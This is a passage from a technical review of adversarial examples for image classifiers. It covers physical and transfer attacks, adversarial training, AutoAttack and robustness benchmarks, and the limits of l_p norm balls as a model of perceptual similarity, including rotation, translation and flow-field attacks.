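The FGSM row comes from an earlier point in training, which is why its accuracy on unaltered images is lower. Raising ε from 2 to 16 allows eight times as much change to each pixel value but lowers accuracy under the basic iterative attack by only 5.5 points. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack left less than 1% of images correctly labelled. So nearly every image had a mislabelled version within that bound, and the basic iterative attack failed to find many of them.

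### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether adversarial images still fool the model through a camera, where an attacker has no control over exact pixel values. They printed original and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, without fixing the angle or distance. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find and crop the pictures. They did not adapt the attack to the camera. They tested each combination of attack and budget on 102 randomly chosen images.

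To measure how many adversarial images stop working, they defined a destruction rate. For the k-th image, let c_k be 1 if the model labels the original correctly, a_k be 1 if it mislabels the adversarial version, and r_k be 1 if it labels the photograph of the adversarial version correctly. Each is 0 otherwise. Then

d = Σ c_k·a_k·r_k / Σ c_k·a_k

The denominator counts the images on which the attack worked in digital form, and the numerator counts those that the model labels correctly once they are photographed. Both counts exclude images that the model mislabels even when unaltered. The same formula works for any other transformation, such as blurring.

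At ε = 16, the top-1 destruction rate was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. The next table lists these rates with the model's accuracy on the adversarial images before and after they were photographed.

| Attack, ε = 16 | Accuracy, digital | Accuracy, photographed | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
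|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was nearly perfect on digital images but became the weakest of the three on photographs, while FGSM remained almost as effective as before. Each rate for random images comes from only about 50 to 80 images, so chance alone would typically shift it by five to seven percentage points, but the gaps between the attacks are much wider.

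Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full allowed amount in one step. The iterative methods adjust values in response to one another, so the result can depend on exact combinations that printing and photography disturb. Their tests with simulated transformations on 1,000 images fit this account. Changes of brightness and contrast, which alter the whole picture uniformly, undid the attack in fewer than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative images and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class ones. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, undid it in up to 80% or 90% of the iterative images, and FGSM images again survived best.

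The prefiltered column comes from a second experiment, meant to represent an attacker who picks the most promising images. Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the model labelled correctly when unaltered and mislabelled when adversarial, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top prediction. The selected FGSM images survived the camera better at all four budgets tested. For the two iterative methods, the destruction rate unexpectedly went up in all eight combinations of method and budget.

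Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", which are lost when the image is photographed. The filter would then select the most fragile images. The filtered FGSM images recovered less often. They should have recovered more often if the filter were just picking pictures that the model classifies easily, and such pictures recover more readily. Kurakin and colleagues also point out that the iterative attacks fooled the model on fewer photographs overall in the prefiltered case, but this is weaker evidence because a random sample includes images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

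### Transfer to other models

In a demonstration, the printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different classifier. To measure how often this happens, Kurakin and colleagues used one network to make adversarial images from 1,000 photographs, then tested them on other networks. Their transfer rate is the share of images fooling the first network that also fool the second.

The transfer rate at ε = 16 between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights was 56% for FGSM, 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the least-likely-class method. The rates from Inception v3 to the newer Inception v4 were 47%, 33% and 9%, respectively. Methods that fooled their target network more reliably produced images that transferred less often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that this may be because iterative methods overfit to the particular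 weights of one network, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

The transfer rate makes FGSM look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out images on which the attack failed against the first network. When every image is counted, the second copy of Inception v3 mislabelled 52% of FGSM images and 51% of basic iterative ones. The basic iterative method fooled the first network more often, which made up for its poorer transfer. For least-likely-class images the figure was 32%, not far above the roughly 22% that such a network gets wrong without any attack.

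Attacks also transfer better between networks when ε is larger. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the first network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second grew by more than 20%. An attacker without access to the target network therefore has a reason to make larger, more visible changes than would be needed against a known model.

### Momentum and input diversity

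Two variants of the basic iterative method improve transfer without a larger budget. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that FGSM underfits the network, because the linear approximation fails over long steps, while the iteration overfits it by following each new gradient into a poor local maximum. They kept a running sum g of past gradients and took the sign of that:

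g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇L(x_t, y)/‖∇L(x_t, y)‖_1

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})

The number μ controls how much the earlier gradients carry over into each step, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary iteration. Dividing each gradient by its l_1 norm puts them all on the same scale, since their sizes can differ greatly from step to step. Dong and colleagues ran T steps of size α = ε/T, which together cannot leave the ball, so the result needs no clipping to it.

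Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. The ordinary iteration moves that value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the running sum is 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value goes up at every step. Momentum keeps the value moving in the persistent direction despite brief reversals, which are perhaps more likely to be quirks of one network.

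Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a remedy for overfitting from ordinary training, where researchers vary the training images at random. At each step, their attack computes the gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the current image:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α·sign(∇L(T(x_t; p), y)) )

With probability p, the function T enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros in random positions. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The gradient passes back through the transformation, so the update still applies to the original pixel grid. Xie and colleagues used p = 0.5. Raising p to 1 improves transfer further but weakens the attack on the known network, because the attack then never computes a gradient on the untransformed image.

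The tests of all these attacks used ε = 15 and 5,000 images that every network in the study labelled correctly. The next table gives the percentage of images that each network mislabels when the attacker knows only Inception v3. The last column is for a network trained partly on adversarial images made with other networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
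|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Basic iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| With input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Together the two changes raise transfer to Inception v4 more than fourfold. Dong and colleagues found the same ordering, with transfer rates of 22.8% for the basic iteration, 28.2% for FGSM and 48.8% with momentum. The attacks fooled the adversarially trained network much less often. To attack such networks, Dong and colleagues targeted several known networks at once by averaging their class scores before the softmax function, reasoning that an image which fools several networks will probably fool another.

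Their method won both attack contests in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Xie and colleagues later reached an average success rate of 73.0% against the competition's best defences and official baselines, 6.6 percentage points higher than the winning entry's.

The table's 99.9% success rate for the basic iteration against Inception v3 conflicts with Kurakin and colleagues' earlier tests, in which the model still labelled about a quarter of the images correctly. Both sets of tests used the same step size, the same rule for the number of steps and almost the same budget. The cause is unclear, but comparing success rates from different papers evidently requires some caution, even when the attack has the same name and settings.

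### What adversarial training achieved

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of unaltered and FGSM images. The trained model labelled 76.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. The training at first seemed to work too well, because an attack should not make images easier to classify.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to recognise the change and work out the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because iterative attacks produce more varied changes. For one-step tests, they recommended using the model's predicted label instead of the correct one.

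One-step training did not protect against iterative attacks, even when it avoided label leaking. A network trained on one-step least-likely-class images had 73.9% accuracy against that attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% against the iterative version. The iterative version reduced a network with no such training to 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples and gained nothing. They thought much larger networks might be necessary.

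Mądry and colleagues had more success the following year with smaller images. They trained on PGD examples and found that network size mattered a great deal. Small networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network ten times wider. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under their strongest attack. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of a digit network without adversarial training to 6.4%.

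They argued that the shape of the loss surface made these figures trustworthy. Runs from random starting points reached peaks that were far apart but similar in height, and the loss in each run leveled off after a few steps. The loss dipped between peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point in the ball. The peaks were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. If their conjecture about PGD holds, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks.

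Restarts still lowered the measured accuracy. With 40 steps of PGD, the digit network kept 93.2% accuracy from one random start and 90.4% from twenty. The full test, with 100 steps and twenty starts, gave 89.3%. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if none of the runs crosses the decision boundary, so when an image lies close to that boundary, a run that reaches a slightly higher loss can change the result.

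Robust accuracy also means little when the budget is so large that the label no longer holds. Mądry and colleagues criticised a report of 70% accuracy on digits at ε = 0.7, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Their own digit network resisted l_2 perturbations of size 4.5 quite well, but they noted that some of the altered digits could have confused a person.

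### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A model shows gradient masking when its gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Its measured robust accuracy is then too high, possibly by a wide margin. One-step training and extreme class scores can cause this, and so can randomness inside the model, which changes the gradient each time it is computed. Against randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step.

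One warning sign is an attack that uses no gradients doing better than one that uses them. Xiao and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 defence in 2020 and reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the defence kept 40.0% accuracy under a gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss, and a second gradient attack did not fool it on any image. Random search, which needs only the model's output scores, reduced its accuracy to 20.4%.

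Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning anything by hand. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, where APGD is their version of PGD that reduces its own step size
- APGD with their scale-free loss, aimed in turn at the nine most probable wrong labels
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
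- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries to the model

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because each one performs badly on some models, and attacks with similar overall success rates may fool a model on different images.

In tests of the attack on 49 models from published papers, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero.

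Croce and Hein's averages over 43 models suggest that the cross-entropy loss weakened ordinary PGD more than its fixed step size did. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version left 54.84% of images correctly labelled, and APGD left 54.00%. With the scale-free loss, APGD left 48.53%. The difference was extreme on some models, including one CIFAR-10 model on which APGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the scale-free loss.

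Adversarial training remained fairly effective in Croce and Hein's tests. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack fell to 44.04%, from the earlier figure of 47.04% that Croce and Hein give. The model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* had the best CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8/255, with 59.53% compared with the published 62.5%. Several newer defences that had been reported as more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network turned out to be much less robust.

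### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. The model dates from 2024, and its record seems to have stood since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a June paper on new defences, still ranks it first, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard for this ε was published after 2024.

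AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. The second-ranked model on RobustBench adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the leading network's own score. RobustBench uses the lower figure in its ranking.

ImageNet is harder, and its usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on 1,000 images, below the published figure of 33.38%. This is one model's result, so it is only a lower limit on the best robust accuracy today. *VanillaBench* counts 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard at this budget.

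The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They still train with the iterative attack, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 for each image. The previous best accuracy under AutoAttack was about 71%. Most of the gain over earlier work came from a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

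Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much larger networks and datasets could improve robustness by training networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality. They modelled the loss as a floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the number of training images grows. The floor and the second term also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, about the same as their estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model needed, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. They concluded that further progress would need better training methods, better network designs, and attacks that produce only images that still fit their original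 labels.

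## Formal arguments about norm balls and similarity

A norm ball can include misleading images or leave out images that look similar to the original, and changing its radius to fix one problem tends to make the other worse.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Sharif and colleagues state the two requirements as conditions on a distance D and a budget ε. Let x be the original image and x' the altered one. Nearness is necessary for similarity if

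x' looks similar to x ⇒ D(x, x') ≤ ε

which means that the ball contains every similar-looking image. Nearness is sufficient if

D(x, x') ≤ ε ⇒ x' looks similar to x

which means that every image in the ball looks similar.

If nearness is not necessary for similarity, an attacker who searches only the ball will miss some stealthy images, and a defender who trains only on the ball leaves the model unprotected against them. If nearness is not sufficient, an attacker who relies on a small distance may produce an image that a person would notice or label differently. The defender is worse off, because adversarial training then teaches the model to keep the original label on images that people would label differently. That may be extremely hard to learn, and if the model does learn it, its labels for those images will differ from people's.

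Raising ε adds images to the ball and never removes any, so it can only make necessity easier to satisfy and sufficiency harder. Both conditions can hold at x only if every image that looks similar to x is nearer to x than every image that looks different. A single pair of images can therefore rule out every choice of ε. Suppose a looks similar to x, b does not, and both are at distance s from x. If ε is at least s, the ball contains b, so nearness is not sufficient. If ε is less than s, the ball omits a, so nearness is not necessary.

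Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) give such a case for labels in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an l_∞ size of 240/255. The picture still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change in saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. Sharif and colleagues mention setting a separate threshold for each image, but that would not help here because all four changes start from the same photograph.

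Combining several measures does not automatically help either. Requiring an altered image to satisfy two limits rules out everything that either limit rules out, while requiring it to satisfy only one lets in everything that either limit wrongly allows. For example, allowing small rotations as well as small l_∞ changes adds some similar images that the l_∞ ball left out, but any misleading images in the ball remain.

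### What an l_p norm leaves out

Pairs like this are easy to find because of how the norms are defined. Wang and Bovik (2009) made this argument in *Mean Squared Error*, before anyone had reported adversarial examples for deep networks. The mean squared error is ‖δ‖_2²/n, so among images of one size it ranks changes exactly as l_2 does. According to Wang and Bovik, engineers who use it, or any other l_p measure, to judge how faithful a copy is implicitly assume that all pixels are equally important and that the arrangement of the pixels, the signs of the errors, and the errors' relation to the original image do not matter.

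The norm sums |δ_1|^p, |δ_2|^p and so on, so it doesn't depend on the order of the changes, their signs or the image x. The same holds for l_0, which is a count, and l_∞, which is a maximum. There are 12 ways to place the two changes in the earlier four-pixel perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) and four ways to choose their signs. All 48 resulting perturbations have the same size under every l_p norm, and for a real image the number is enormous.

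Wang and Bovik used pictures to show how much the missing information matters. Raising every pixel of a photograph by 20 levels out of 255 only makes it brighter, while moving each pixel up or down by 20 levels at random covers it in noise. They also added the same error image to two photographs. The error was much less disturbing in the photograph it closely matched. Noise of equal strength across a portrait stood out on the smooth areas of the face and was barely visible in textured areas. They then sorted the pixels of a photograph by brightness and applied the same rearrangement to a noisy copy. The distance between the two stayed the same, but the noise looked much worse. These demonstrations rely on the reader's eyes rather than on an experiment with observers, though the differences are large.

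For an l_p ball to be both necessary and sufficient for similarity, people would have to treat all rearrangements and sign changes of a perturbation alike. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. One perturbation of such an image might move every value up or down by 8/255, while another might turn a black patch of 7 by 7 pixels white.

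| Perturbation | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±8/255 on every value | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| 7×7 patch, black to white | 147 | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |

The l_2 lengths nearly agree because a change of c on all n values has squared length nc², the same as a full change from 0 to 1 in a fraction c² of them. For c = 8/255 that fraction is about a thousandth, which is about 49 pixels here and a single pixel in a 32 by 32 image. An l_2 bound of 12.2 therefore allows either faint grain over the whole picture or a solid white square of 49 pixels.

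An l_2 budget large enough to allow the grain can also allow a change of subject. Suppose the object that gives the picture its label covers 1% of the area, and someone paints over it, changing its pixel values by 0.3 in root mean square. That change has an l_2 length of about 11.6, less than the grain's. An l_∞ budget of 8/255 would exclude both the white square and the painted-over object, but it still would not distinguish a random pattern of plus and minus signs from one that draws a faint shape.

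### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the argument in terms of labels instead of appearance. They assume an oracle O that returns the label people would give an image, or a garbage label ⊥ if people could not label it. Let f be the model and x an image that f labels correctly.

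A sensitivity-based adversarial example, the usual kind, is an image x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that O(x*) = O(x) but does not include this as a condition.

An invariance-based adversarial example also satisfies ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, but f(x*) = f(x), while O(x*) differs from O(x) and is not ⊥. People would give the altered image a new label, but the model keeps the old one. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Without the distance limit, such examples would be trivial to find, because any unaltered digit that the model mistakes for a 3 would qualify.

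A model can be immune to sensitivity-based adversarial examples but vulnerable to invariance-based ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives the extreme case of a model that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation changes its answer, even one that turns the picture into something else. A less extreme model first rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white, so a pixel at 0 can rise to 0.49 without affecting the output. This makes the model very robust under l_∞, but strokes drawn in medium grey, which a person can read, vanish before the model classifies the digit.

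Jacobsen and colleagues also show how one flaw can appear as either kind of error. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Their model ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates but still reaches nearly 100% accuracy on test points. The same flaw appears in a two-coordinate example where the model uses only the first coordinate and places the boundary at 1.15. The point (1, 0.83) is about 1.3 from the centre, so it is on the outer sphere, but the model classifies it as inner. An attacker who reaches this point from (1.3, 0), also on the outer sphere, has changed the model's answer without changing the true label. If the attacker starts from (1, 0), on the inner sphere, the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. Testing only one kind of attack would miss the flaw for half the starting points.

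### Misalignment and the choice of budget

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than all images with a different label. A distance is misaligned if this fails even once. They also define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation, where y is the correct label of x:

ε*(x) = min{ ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

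Let b be an image at distance ε*(x) from x with a different label. If the norm is misaligned at x, there is typically an image a that still has the label y but is farther from x than b. The definition also covers ties and cases in which the nearer image is garbage, which this argument leaves aside. A budget below ε*(x) leaves image a outside the ball, so a model can be fully robust at x and still misclassify image a. A budget of ε*(x) or more puts b inside the ball, so a model that is robust at x must mislabel b as y.

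Too large a budget forces a mistake on b, while too small a budget only fails to prevent a mistake on a, which the model may well classify correctly anyway. This gives researchers who have to choose an imperfect budget some reason to err on the small side. A single budget for a whole dataset would also have to stay below ε*(x) for every image in it, including those whose subject is small.

To show the misalignment, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of l_2 length 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change of length 22. They also added random perturbations of the same lengths, which they describe as imperceptible, to the original photographs. A model should keep its prediction under the random perturbation and change it when the object is replaced, but any l_2 bound that allows one change also allows the other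 because they have the same length.

The problem also occurs with l_∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite a result by Co and colleagues in which a pattern of l_∞ size 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Kurakin and colleagues had the impression that changes of this size look like slight noise. That may be true of a random pattern, which Tramèr and colleagues call semantically meaningless.

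Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task in which a model trained with too large a budget still does well on ordinary tests, so those tests don't reveal the problem. In simplified form, each input has a feature u, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true label, and a feature v, equal to +1 or −1, which in general has almost nothing to do with the label. Researchers discard unusual cases when they collect data, and in the remaining data v has the same sign as the label 99% of the time. A model that uses only v is then 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also 99%. But changing u by slightly more than ½ flips the true label without changing the model's answer. At that budget, every input has some altered version that the model gets wrong.

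They suggest that handwritten digits contain features like v. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in the standard dataset it predicts this fairly well and is robust to l_∞ changes of 0.4. In a human study, they also found invariance-based examples for real digit models within the usual perturbation budgets.

### Why a perfect distance would solve the task

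An aligned distance would eliminate the trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

Suppose a distance is aligned. A classifier can then store one correctly labelled example from each class, a_1 to a_C, and give any new image x the label of the nearest example. If the true label of x is y, then a_y is the only example with the same label as x. By alignment, a_y is closer to x than any other example, so the classifier returns y. It therefore never makes a mistake, and it needs only a thousand labelled images for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

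Conversely, a perfect classifier f gives an aligned distance, which is 0 when f gives two images the same label and 1 otherwise. Any two images with the same label are then closer than any two with different labels. But this distance is of little use for bounding perturbations. The ball of radius ½ around a picture of a goldfinch is the set of all goldfinch pictures, and anyone who could compute that set would already have solved the problem that robust training is meant to help with.

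The lemma applies only to perfect distances. A distance that gets nearly all comparisons right yields a classifier that is nearly always right, and researchers can build such classifiers. Suppose that for each pair of classes the distance fails in at most a fraction η of randomly chosen comparisons. The nearest-example rule makes C − 1 comparisons per image, so on average it misclassifies at most a fraction (C − 1)η of images. With ten classes and η = 0.1%, that is at most 0.9%. The proof does not rule out a measure that is much better than an l_p norm.

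A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker can look for the exceptions, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that all the distances computed from neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack. But alignment is a stricter standard than a budget needs. It requires a picture of a goldfinch in flight to be closer to a picture of a goldfinch on a branch than any other picture is, whereas a budget only has to separate acceptable changes to one picture from unacceptable ones. The lemma also doesn't apply to invisibility, because a measure that predicts whether people can see a faint pattern must model eyesight but doesn't need to recognise objects.

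Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that is imperfect but drops the symmetries of the l_p norms. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and write g(x, u) for the distance at which that happens. The threat of a perturbation is

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(δ·u, 0)/g(x, u)

In practice, they estimate the unsafe directions at x as those pointing towards training images with other labels. Suppose (1, 0) is the only such direction and the label changes after a distance of 10. Then (5, 0) has threat 0.5, while (−5, 0) and (0, 5) have threat 0, although all three have the same size under every l_p norm. The set of perturbations below a given threat is convex, so an iterative attack can still project onto it. In tests on ImageNet, this set included noise, blur and compression far outside the usual norm balls and excluded changes that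 altered the label. But the measure depends on the training images and may underrate a change towards something missing from them.

### Norm bounds as a minimum requirement

Defenders of norm bounds need only claim that everything in the ball looks similar to the original, not that the ball contains everything that looks similar. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), researchers originally kept the ball small so that people could not perceive the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues concede that l_p bounds match real threats poorly and that robustness within them does not imply robustness to anything more realistic. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails within these bounds will also fail under more realistic threats. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) similarly argues that any reasonable definition of imperceptible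 change should include small l_∞ perturbations.

The logic is sound if the ball B is small enough to lie entirely inside S, the set of all changes to x that preserve its label. Every change in B is then also in S, so the worst loss over B cannot exceed the worst loss over S. A failure in B is therefore a real failure, and robust accuracy over B is an upper limit on robust accuracy over S. On that assumption, the leading CIFAR-10 model's score at 8/255 is also the most it could achieve against all label-preserving changes. *Position* (2025), a pessimistic paper about adversarial research on language models, counts l_p robustness among "toy" problems that remain largely unsolved, so testing even this minimum requirement still exposes faults.

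The necessary size of the ball is harder to settle by argument. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) traces the l_∞ limit to Goodfellow and colleagues' point that, ideally, a change smaller than the precision of the pixels, 1/255 for an ordinary image file, cannot alter the true class. Few would dispute that, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight times that precision. *RobustBench* takes its budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the label "should" stay the same.

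*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as small enough for this purpose. At 16/255, it reports that some altered images look unchanged and others look partly modified. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can gradually turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into another, though some defences aim to be robust at that budget. The argument for norm bounds therefore answers the insufficiency objection only at budgets where people still give images their original label.

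Training a model to meet even a sound requirement may have side effects. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found that models robust only to l_∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended models. The requirement restricts a model's behavior only inside the ball, so the cause is presumably what the model learns from such training about larger changes.

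Choosing a small budget does not answer the objection that the ball omits similar images. If B is only part of S, good performance on B implies nothing about the rest of S. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that scaling, rotating and shifting every CIFAR-10 test image produced no image within the usual l_p budgets, though people would find each altered image very similar to its original. Locus Lab (2020), a machine-learning research group, makes the same point about lighting, weather and viewing angle, and adds that a ball large enough to include such changes is often unreasonably large. For the rose hip photograph, an l_∞ ball that includes the blurred version has a radius of at least 240/255, larger even than the budget of 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues criticised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,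 treats the norm ball as a model of what an attacker may do, not as a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

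## Tests with similar-looking images outside the ball

Small rotations, shifts and colour changes can move an image far outside the usual norm balls while its subject stays easy to recognise. Several groups have used such changes to test models that resist attacks inside a ball, and most of those models failed. Only some of these groups checked with people whether the altered images look similar to the originals.

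### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which first appeared as "A rotation and a translation suffice", let an attacker turn an image by up to 30° either way and then shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. That is three pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 24 for ImageNet. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

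u' = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v' = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The attacker therefore chooses only three numbers: the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. Black pixels fill any gaps at the edges.

The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so they can search almost exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an attack as successful if any combination produced a wrong label. They also tried a single random change, the worst of ten random changes, and a gradient search that took 200 PGD steps in the three parameters. The next table gives the percentage of images that each model labels correctly.

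| Images and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| Digits, l_∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

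Adversarial training inside an l_∞ ball barely helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy on digits. The drop was clearest for shifts alone. Under the worst shift of up to three pixels, the standard digit model was 89.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 34.1% accurate.

The gradient search, which works well inside norm balls, did worse than ten random guesses in every row. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where such a search can get stuck. On digits, they also found large flat regions where the gradient gives the search no direction. A defender who tested only with a gradient attack would badly overestimate a model's accuracy against rotations and shifts.

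Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers placed the images on a larger black canvas so nothing was cut off, and trained new models on the padded images. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

### The distance a small shift covers

A norm compares the pixels at the same position in both images, so a shifted edge counts as a large change. Suppose a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 96 values from 1 to 0. The l_∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the l_2 distance is √96, or about 9.8. In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, the same shift reverses nearly every value. The l_2 distance is close to its maximum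 of √3072 ≈ 55.4, though the picture is still a checkerboard.

Sharif and colleagues measured two of Engstrom and colleagues' images, a dog that the model classified as a cat and a horse that it classified as a truck. Both differed from their originals in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values. The l_2 distances were at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the l_∞ distances were at least 0.87 out of 1. These distances are about 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 and 8/255. An l_2 ball large enough to include either image would also include images with every pixel value changed by more than a quarter of its range.

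### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

A rotation moves all the pixels according to one rule, but Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) let each pixel move separately in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Each pixel p of the new image takes its value from a point in the original that lies a small displacement (Δu_p, Δv_p) away. Together, these displacements form a flow field f.

The point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones and gives closer pixels more weight. Along a single row, a point three tenths of the way from a pixel of value 100 to one of value 200 gets the value 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. This average changes smoothly with the displacement, which means that the attacker can compute gradients with respect to the flow and minimise

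L_adv(x, f) + τ·L_flow(f)

The first term falls as the model gets closer to a chosen wrong label. The second is the total variation of the flow, summed over each pixel p and its neighbours q:

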